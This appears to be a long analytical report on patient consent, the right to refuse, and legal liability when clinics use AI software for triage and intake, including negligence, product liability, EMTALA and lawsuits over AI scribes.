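The clinic can check whether the notice works by asking a sample of patients, "Who will read your answers before the visit?" Li and colleagues suggest aiming for at least 80 percent understanding. Patients who click to agree but wrongly believe a nurse will read their answers have not given informed consent.

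### Whether a human route must exist

Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, point out that a patient who refuses AI may want the clinic to keep a program out of her care or her data away from a vendor, or she may want it to provide another way of doing the work, which takes staff and money. They find a much stronger case for honoring the first request than the second. They also doubt that patients have a general right to choose which tools a clinician uses to think.

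This works well in variant 2, where the nurse could honour a refusal by ignoring or closing the score. The distinction doesn't hold in variant 3, because a person must assess any patient the software doesn't. If the clinic accepts her refusal but doesn't offer a nurse, it has turned her away.

Yu argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if patients have a clinically reasonable alternative. A respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, wanted the alternative to be "equally available" and thought patients otherwise had a right they couldn't use. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* mentions a proposed EU charter that would go further by granting a right to meaningful human contact and a right not to be subject to automated medical decisions.

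A clinic that bought the software because it has too few nurses can still offer patients a choice, since it needs only enough nurses for those who refuse. Running both services therefore need not undo the gain. A month's trial would show how many patients refuse, and the software should free some nurse time for them. The nurse could also work for another organisation, such as a regional advice line. If a clinic can't provide a nurse in either way, its patients are not really consenting to variant 3, and the case for using it has to rest on evidence that it is safe.

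General practices in England must already let patients contact them online, by telephone or in person. Under the current contract, they must keep online requests open from 8 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. on weekdays, as the government announced in *Better access to GPs with same day appointments for urgent care*. They must also publish opening times for all three, according to the BMA's *GP contract changes England 2026/27*. But in a survey reported in Healthwatch's *How will the new GP contract improve the experience* (2026), 66 percent of people wanted a choice between telephone, online and in-person booking, and only 30 percent said that practices always offered it. Some people interviewed for *Under-served groups’ perspectives on mitigating digital exclusion within healthcare* had gone to their surgery in person, but the receptionist told them to telephone or go online.

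A telephone line staffed by people also doesn't guarantee that a person will make the triage decision. *Choreographing Triage* (Brenman, Spitters and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 600 hours of observing staff and patients at three English practices. At one, a receptionist filled in the online form for patients who telephoned or came to the desk, and their requests joined the same digital list as everyone else's. A doctor read that list and made the decisions. If software decided instead, as in variant 3, patients who telephoned would speak to a person but still get the program's decision. The sample notice therefore offers to "have a nurse decide" rather than to let the patient speak to someone.

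### Whether a longer wait makes the choice unfree

Temsah and colleagues hold that patients who refuse should not face coercion, disadvantage or reduced care, yet they list slower review among the consequences that clinicians should explain. In triage, delay is the main harm. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* rules out only "unjustified delay", which leaves the clinic to decide which delays are justified.

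At one practice that Brenman and colleagues studied, patients who asked a receptionist for an appointment waited much longer than those who used the online system, which a partner there called a "quick way in". At another practice, a doctor deliberately gave a frequent caller a later slot, hoping she would learn to manage on her own. A clinic could use the same method to punish patients for avoiding software, though that wasn't this doctor's aim.

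Patients can still choose freely if refusing the AI means waiting somewhat longer. Nurses can handle only so many calls, and patients who ask for a particular doctor also expect to wait longer. The choice is not free if the clinic makes the wait longer than necessary, for example by reserving early appointments for people who use the AI. It is also not free if the wait is dangerous, because the patient must then accept the AI or go without any assessment.

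Suppose the jaw-pain patient refuses the chat and a nurse rings back in 20 minutes. If both routes draw on the same appointments, she has lost little by choosing a human decision. If the nurse rings back the next day, the patient may already be dead. The clinic can't justify that delay on the grounds that most callers are well, because it doesn't yet know which ones are. It should set the maximum wait for a nurse on the basis that each caller's urgency is unknown. Whatever the wait, anyone who refuses the chat should still see the list of danger signs. Under the November framework, the clinic must also tell a patient if refusing increases her risk, and then respect her decision.

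When no staff are available, such as overnight, a clinic has a few honest options. It can direct patients to a nurse line run by someone else. It can let the software book urgent visits and hold every low urgency rating for a nurse to check in the morning. Or it can close the chat and show only the emergency advice, which is safest if the software is untested but deprives patients of useful help if the software is good. English practices have less freedom during the day. Healthwatch reports that they may no longer tell patients to call back another day.

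### Emergencies, incapacity, children and limited English

Bignami, Berdini and Bellini (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, report that Kenneth Iserson, an emeritus professor of emergency medicine at the University of Arizona, thinks the existing emergency exception to consent should cover AI used on unconscious or unstable patients. That is sensible for a risk score in an ambulance or resuscitation room, where staff could not usefully ask these patients for consent.

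The emergency exception is hard to apply to a triage chat because the chat exists to find out whether there is an emergency. Koliou and colleagues also stress that time pressure doesn't remove the need to seek consent from patients who can decide. But Yu warns that a long disclosure may delay urgent care. If a patient types that she has crushing chest pain, the program should stop and tell her to call 911 without asking for her consent.

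Li and colleagues would defer consent in emergencies and complete it as soon as possible. In triage, this amounts to notifying patients late, because they cannot consent to a decision that has already taken effect. The notice is still worth giving because patients can then correct their history and ask a clinician to review their urgency level.

Koliou and colleagues say that AI must not determine whether a patient is capable of deciding. In variant 1 a nurse might notice confused answers, but a fluent summary could hide the confusion, which is another reason for her to see the original text. In variant 3 the clinic could ask whether the person typing is the patient or someone helping, and send anyone whose answers contradict each other to a nurse.

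A parent usually provides both a child's medical history and the consent. Koliou and colleagues note that a child's assent is not valid consent, that clinicians should still involve children in a way that suits their age, and that the rules differ between countries. Yu observes that teenagers may be comfortable with a chatbot when their parents are not. A 15-year-old who contacts the clinic alone about contraception may care more about whether a parent can read the chat than about the use of AI, and the clinic should tell her whether a parent can read it before she types anything.

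Patients with limited English are likely to do worst. A nurse quoted in *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, a Swedish study, described patients who used the application only to write that they wanted to speak English. Their histories could then take 20 minutes or more to collect. Staff interviewed for *Patient safety practices in an innovative digital landscape* reported that some patients could not use Swedish digital care at all because it did not offer their language. Alamoudi and colleagues warn that software tuned to majority-language patients may systematically underestimate how urgently people need care when they describe their symptoms differently.

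The notice must be translated, but a patient who reads in Spanish that the program can miss serious illness still hasn't learned that it may miss more of it in Spanish. Unless the clinic has tested the program in her language, it should offer her an interpreter and a nurse. Brenman and colleagues watched an older man with little English struggle to explain himself to a receptionist until he just repeated the name of Magdalena, a care coordinator from his home country. A form would have recorded almost nothing, but Magdalena knew his history and arranged for him to see someone immediately.

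### Consent in admission forms

Many clinics would prefer to add a sentence about AI to the forms that patients already sign. Iserson told Kusterbeck that patients need to know whenever AI contributes to clinical decisions, including triage, but that the general consent-for-treatment form can usually cover this if it mentions AI explicitly and clinicians are ready to discuss it. In a busy emergency department, the alternative might be a separate form for every tool, which patients would be no more likely to read.

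Spector-Bagdady and London call this "front-door consent" and conclude that it is coerced and often unwitting. The forms are so long and complex that patients rarely read or understand them, and patients must accept the terms or go without care at that clinic. Privacy law has the same problem. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) describes how American organisations post a notice and then treat anyone who keeps doing business with them as having agreed.

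Their criticism is largely right about triage, and the timing of consent strengthens it. In variant 3, the patient signs the admission form when she arrives for her visit, four days after the software made its decision. A registration form she signed years earlier did come before the decision, but a sentence such as "we may use AI tools in your care" wouldn't tell her that a program decides how soon she sees a doctor. Neither form offers her a nurse instead. A clinic could not defend variant 3 by claiming that she agreed to it in either form.

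The form works better as a notice. For a risk score on a nurse's screen, the November framework requires little more than a general written disclosure, and interested patients can ask about it. Even then, a poster or web page that patients can see before they call would reach them sooner.

The sample notice is open to the same criticism, because people click "I agree" as carelessly as they sign forms. According to the Stanford commentary, consent to privacy policies fails because people can't read them all, understand them, evaluate the risks, or act on their conclusions. Patients can read a one-minute notice, the clinic can test whether they understand it, and they can act on it if a nurse answers the telephone. But they can't evaluate the risk, because they can't tell whether missing 5 emergencies in 100 is good or bad for a program of this kind. Someone at the clinic who has seen the outcomes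 and can switch the program off has to make that judgement before the notice goes up.

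## Liability when a patient was not told

Suppose that in variant 3 the jaw-pain patient has a heart attack on the third day of her wait. She survives with lasting heart damage and learns from her records that no human had read her answers. She could sue the clinic for careless triage, lack of informed consent, battery or breach of a disclosure statute, and she could also sue the company that made the software.

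No court appears to have decided a case about undisclosed AI triage or intake. The closest complaint about a chatbot's advice, the Florida man's suit against OpenAI over his pulmonary embolism, was filed only in July 2026. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) also found little formal precedent on who is liable when surgical AI causes harm (*Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*). Any prediction about the jaw-pain case therefore rests on older cases about human mistakes.

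### Negligence in the triage itself

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the clinic owed her a duty of care, that its care fell below what a reasonably competent practitioner would provide in similar circumstances, that this caused her injury, and how much she lost. She doesn't have to prove that anyone hid the AI from her.

The patient could easily prove that the clinic owed her a duty of care, because she was its patient and it invited her to describe her symptoms. To prove that the care was substandard, she would call an experienced triage nurse as an expert witness, who might testify that a woman of 58 with jaw pain and unusual tiredness needs an ECG the same day. The transcript would help because it shows exactly which questions the agent asked, whereas a caller and a nurse may remember a conversation differently.

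A patient may have to sue to get the transcript of her AI triage. The American Medical Association reports in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that a Washington state judge treated the audio of a visit as administrative material, much like a doctor's handwritten notes. The argument for including a triage transcript in the medical record is stronger, because the triage decision was based on it.

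Breach is the weakest element of the patient's claim, because no person made the decision. A clinic is normally liable for a nurse's mistakes because it employs her, but a court cannot ask whether a program was careless. The patient would have to argue that the clinic itself was careless in letting the program decide alone. *Shannon v. McNulty* (1998) offers some support. A health insurer's telephone nurses failed to send a pregnant woman with signs of premature labour to hospital promptly, and her baby died. A Pennsylvania appeals court let the parents sue the insurer both for its nurses' mistakes and for its own carelessness in running the service. The second ground could apply to a clinic that runs a triage program.

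Hashimoto and colleagues say an institution should vet an AI tool, check that it suits the local patients, monitor it and withdraw it if it performs badly. A clinic that never counted missed emergencies would struggle to show that it had done this. A clinic whose figures show that its software misses fewer heart attacks than its nurses did has a real defence, because adopting the software may have been reasonable and one missed case doesn't prove otherwise. The patient could reply that a careful clinic would still have had a nurse check the low-urgency ratings.

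The clinic may also blame the patient. If she felt much worse on the second day and stayed at home, a jury in most states could reduce her award. She can recover only for the harm that the delay caused, so her damages exclude the cost of a heart attack that would have happened anyway.

That rule can leave a family with nothing if the patient dies. Suppose prompt care would have given her a 45 percent chance of survival and the delay cut it to 15 percent. The family loses under the traditional rule because she would probably have died anyway. Some states compensate for the lost chance instead. Under the formula that Massachusetts's highest court adopted in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the family would recover 30 percent of the full loss, or $300,000 if a jury valued the death at $1 million.

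Telling the patient about the AI would not have protected the clinic from this negligence claim. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's supreme court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital patient gave up the right to sue for future negligence. A patient who presses "I agree" accepts the risks that remain when the program is run carefully, but can still sue if the clinic runs it carelessly.

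### Why the informed consent claim often fails on causation

Even if a court accepts that informed consent law covers triage and that the clinic did not disclose a material risk, the patient must still show that she would have acted differently if told, and that doing so would have prevented some of her injury.

To decide whether a patient would have chosen differently if she had been told, most states ask what a reasonable person in her position would have done. The court in *Canterbury* chose that test because an injured patient's own answer is bound to reflect hindsight. Oklahoma and the English courts ask what the particular patient would have done, a test that is easier for her to meet only if the judge or jury believes her.

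The answer depends on what the clinic should have said. If it had told her only that a program would decide how soon she was seen, a reasonable person who suspected a bad tooth might well have carried on, since four days is an ordinary wait for a minor complaint. If it had told her that the program can miss heart attacks and that jaw pain with tiredness can be a sign of one, she would very likely have telephoned or gone to hospital. But the warning about her symptoms would have been her main reason for doing so, and a clinic that failed to give that warning was arguably negligent whether or not it used AI.

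Even if she had telephoned, a nurse might also have told her to wait. Suppose 60 percent of patients in her position would have telephoned after a proper notice, and nurses would have recognised 80 percent of heart attacks like hers. Disclosure would then have led to urgent care in 48 percent of cases, just short of the "more likely than not" standard. The clinic's expert would multiply the figures this way, but a jury that considered each step separately might find for her, since both figures are above half.

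In a negligence claim, the patient does not have to prove the first step, only that competent triage would have sent her to hospital and that she would have gone. Most people would go if their clinic told them they might be having a heart attack.

An informed consent claim is most useful where a negligence claim fails. If the software was as good as a competent nurse but missed a hard case, the patient can still argue that she would have chosen the nurse had she been told. She would need some evidence of that preference from before the injury, such as an earlier request to speak to a person. Without it, the clinic would argue that she would have accepted the software, since patients rarely refuse AI scribes.

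### Battery and the disclosure statutes

The battery claim fails at once because the chat agent never touched her.

Suppose a patient was not told that AI was triaging her, and her heart attack was missed. To sue under a disclosure statute, she must show that the law covered the clinic, that the clinic gave no proper notice, and that the law lets patients sue. The right to sue is usually the hardest to show, because most of these laws leave enforcement to regulators. Some courts accept the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, but she would have to persuade them that the legislature meant the notice to prevent missed heart attacks, and then prove that notice would have prevented hers.

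European patients can claim compensation under the GDPR, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that claimants must prove the breach caused them damage. The court set no minimum level of seriousness for that damage, so even a patient who was triaged correctly might recover something for distress at learning that software had made the decision alone.

### The claim against the software maker

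Hashimoto and colleagues list defective design, inadequate testing, and failure to warn about known limits as the main grounds for suing a developer. To prove a design defect, the patient would usually have to point to a safer design that was practical at the time, such as one that asks everyone with jaw pain about tiredness and breathlessness. Adding those questions would cost little. It is harder to argue that the program should have used a lower cut-off for urgent cases, because the developer can answer that the clinic would have had more false alarms than it could handle.

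Under the learned intermediary rule, makers of drugs and medical devices can often meet their duty to warn by telling the doctor, who then advises the patient. The rule makes little sense in variant 3, where no clinician stands between the program and the patient, so a court might require the developer to warn patients directly. A developer that left its chat window unlabelled could then be liable for failing to warn them. If the developer supplied a clear notice that the clinic removed, it would have a good defence.

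In the United States, the weakest part of a strict product liability claim, which doesn't require proof of carelessness, may be showing that software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, but courts have not settled the question for clinical software. A new EU directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market from December 9, 2026.

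The contract between the developer and the clinic may determine which of them ultimately pays. Hashimoto and colleagues note that companies use disclaimers and indemnity clauses for this purpose. Such clauses don't bind the patient, who can sue both.

### What human review changes

In variant 3, responsibility falls mainly on the clinic and the developer, though a medical director who approved the settings could also be a defendant. The patient has a simpler case when a nurse is involved, as in variant 1, because a jury can compare the nurse's conduct with that of a competent nurse, and the clinic is liable for her conduct as her employer.

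The nurse cannot excuse herself by blaming the summary. Hashimoto and colleagues report that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines and diagnostic software, because doctors must verify critical information themselves. If the summary mentioned the patient's jaw pain and age, the nurse should have recognised the danger. If the agent never asked about tiredness, she is less clearly at fault, and whoever designed the questions may be responsible. If the clinic gave her 200 summaries a shift, its staffing is part of the cause.

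Overriding the software does not necessarily protect a nurse from liability. Hashimoto and colleagues cite a survey of the public in which clinicians who rejected an AI's advice to depart from standard care were no safer from blame when the patient did badly. A nurse who downgrades a case that the software marked urgent is in an even worse position, because the patient's lawyer can show the jury the warning she overrode.

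In variant 2, the nurse bears most of the responsibility because she heard the patient herself. The developer would argue that her decision broke the causal chain between its score and the injury. That argument gives developers an incentive to require human review in their contracts, whether or not the reviewer has time to do it.

### The liability bills of 2026

State legislators introduced about 20 AI liability bills in the first half of 2026 but passed none in that period, according to Manatt Health. One bill would stop developers and the organisations that use their software from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI broke the causal chain. It would remove a defence from both the clinic and the developer in variants 1 and 2.

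Another bill would extend malpractice to negligent or excessive reliance on AI. It would mostly confirm what courts already say about doctors and faulty software, but it would help a patient whose nurse approved every recommendation without reading it. A third bill, which has since failed, would have treated chatbots as products and made their providers strictly liable for injuries, so the jaw-pain patient would not have needed to prove that anyone was careless. A fourth would limit a chatbot proprietor's ability to disclaim liability when wrong information leads to bodily harm.

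Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on developers and let injured people sue. Developers and the organisations that deploy their systems would share liability for reasonably foreseeable harm. A missed heart attack is among the most foreseeable harms from a triage program.

All these proposals address cases in which AI gives bad advice or causes harm. As Manatt Health describes them, none would let a patient recover damages solely because a clinic did not disclose that it used AI software.

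### Emergency departments and the federal screening duty

If the jaw-pain patient walks into an emergency department instead of contacting her clinic, the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) gives her another claim. Whether or not the hospital told her about AI, she can sue it, though not the individual doctor, for failing to give her an appropriate screening examination.

Courts usually ask whether the hospital screened this patient as it screens others with similar symptoms. They leave to malpractice law whether the screening met the professional standard. The courts' test is awkward to apply to software, because a program that underestimates the seriousness of jaw pain does so for every patient, and a hospital could claim that it treats them all alike. The patient would have a stronger case by showing that the program bypassed the hospital's own rules.

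In *Correa v. Hospital San Francisco* (1995), which did not involve software, a 65-year-old woman came to a Puerto Rico hospital with chest pain. The hospital's procedures required staff to take every patient's vital signs and refer patients with chest pain to a doctor immediately, but staff gave her a number and left her waiting for about two hours. She went to another doctor and died later that day. The federal appeals court in Boston upheld a verdict for her family, reasoning that a long enough unjustified delay amounts to refusing to screen. It also said that a screening must be reasonably calculated to identify critical conditions, which gives patients an argument against a program that screens everyone equally badly.

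A low urgency level doesn't violate the Emergency Medical Treatment and Labor Act (EMTALA) by itself, because it only sets the order in which patients are examined. The hospital risks liability if the program leaves a patient with a possible heart attack in the waiting room for hours, or if a lobby kiosk books an appointment for a later day and the patient goes home without an examination. Pressing "I agree" at the kiosk would not change that, because agreeing to a triage program is not the same as refusing an examination.

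A hospital's duty under EMTALA generally begins when the person arrives on hospital property. A patient who uses the hospital's chat agent at home and follows its advice to wait has no EMTALA claim, though she may well have a negligence claim.

### Lawsuits over recorded visits

The most closely related litigation concerns ambient scribes, and several of the cases involve one company's product, Abridge. A patient who visited a Sharp HealthCare clinic in San Diego in July 2025 did not know a scribe was running until he read his notes, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. The complaint also alleges that Sharp falsely documented patients' consent (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm that tracks AI privacy suits, lists similar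 allegations in *Stewart v. Kurien*, another California case.

In April 2026 three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare. The complaint their lawyers filed in federal court, Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), alleges that the systems sent conversations to outside servers without clear notice. Alston & Bird, a law firm that analysed the case, notes that the patients did not sue Abridge, the vendor. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reports that Abridge's website offers clinicians a script for asking permission. Providing a script can make it easier for a vendor to argue that the clinic was responsible for not telling patients.

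In the most recent case, a parent alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital let Abridge use recordings of children's visits to improve its products, and that nobody told her an AI scribe was in use. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, which Van Alstin reported on November 29, 2026, in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes another class action, which relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

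Two cases about telephone calls are closer to intake. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a patient sued over software that transcribed and analysed calls to dental practices. The defendants won because federal wiretap law exempts a communications service acting in the ordinary course of its business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Heartland Dental, RingCentral Beat AI Call-Transcription Suit* (2026). In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a caller ordering pizza gave her name, address and card number to an AI agent she thought was a Domino's employee, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

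Judge Susan Illston refused ConverseNow's request to dismiss the case, according to Duane Morris' *Northern District of California Allows CIPA Claims Against AI Pizza Ordering Assistant* (2025). She based the vendor's status on its capability, so a vendor that could use the calls for its own purposes is an outsider listening in, not just an extension of the restaurant. A triage vendor that trains its models on patients' calls would be in the same position. Claims of real-time interception against the meeting transcriber Otter.ai also survived a partial dismissal, according to Mealey's' *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

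| Case | Who is suing whom | Main claims | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare* | Patient against a San Diego health system | Recording without consent; false notes of consent | Open in April 2026 |
| *Washington v. Sutter Health* | Three patients against two Californian health systems | State and federal recording laws, medical confidentiality, unfair competition, intrusion | Early stage in April 2026 |
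| Dayton Children's suit | Parent against an Ohio children's hospital | Undisclosed recording and sharing with the vendor | Pending in November 2026 |
| *Lisota v. Heartland Dental* | Dental patient against a dental company and a phone company | Federal wiretap law | Defendants won in January 2026 |
| *Taylor v. ConverseNow* | Pizza customer against an AI phone vendor | California recording law | Survived a motion to dismiss in August 2025 |

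Patients sue over recording partly because they don't have to prove that it made them ill. The Sutter complaint seeks $5,000 for each violation of California's recording law. It also cites a state law that allows $1,000 for negligently released medical information without proof of actual damage. A California clinic that secretly recorded 10,000 triage calls would be exposed to $50 million in damages at $5,000 a call, even if it judged the urgency of every call correctly. A patient with jaw pain who spoke to a synthetic voice on a recorded call might win a claim over the recording more easily than one over the absence of a nurse.

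Complying with federal privacy law is only a partial defence. According to HIPAA Journal, a trade publication, HIPAA doesn't require patients' consent to a scribe if the vendor has signed the proper contract with the health system. The California statutes impose separate duties, and a clinic that checked only HIPAA could miss them.

### What malpractice insurers advise

Malpractice insurers advise doctors to keep written records. The Texas Medical Liability Trust recommends recording AI's role in any clinical decision, including the date, the application, the patient's condition and the reasons for following or rejecting its recommendation. It also advises offering options to patients who opt out. In her guide for MedPro, Cascella recommends documenting the consent discussion and putting copies of any forms in the patient's record.

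This advice assumes a clinician who can write down her reasons. In variant 3 the clinic would instead have to automatically save the exact notice the patient saw, when she agreed to it, the software version, her answers, and whether the nurse line was open at the time. Those records would show whether she had a real choice, and could help either side. A log showing that she pressed "I agree" at 2 a.m., when no nurse was available, would be poor evidence of consent.

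The Sharp allegations illustrate the risk of recording consent automatically. If software inserts "patient informed and consented" into every note, the sentence doesn't prove that any particular patient was informed or consented, and one patient who can show that it is false gives a jury reason to doubt the rest of the record. A clinic should let staff enter the sentence only after the consent conversation has taken place.
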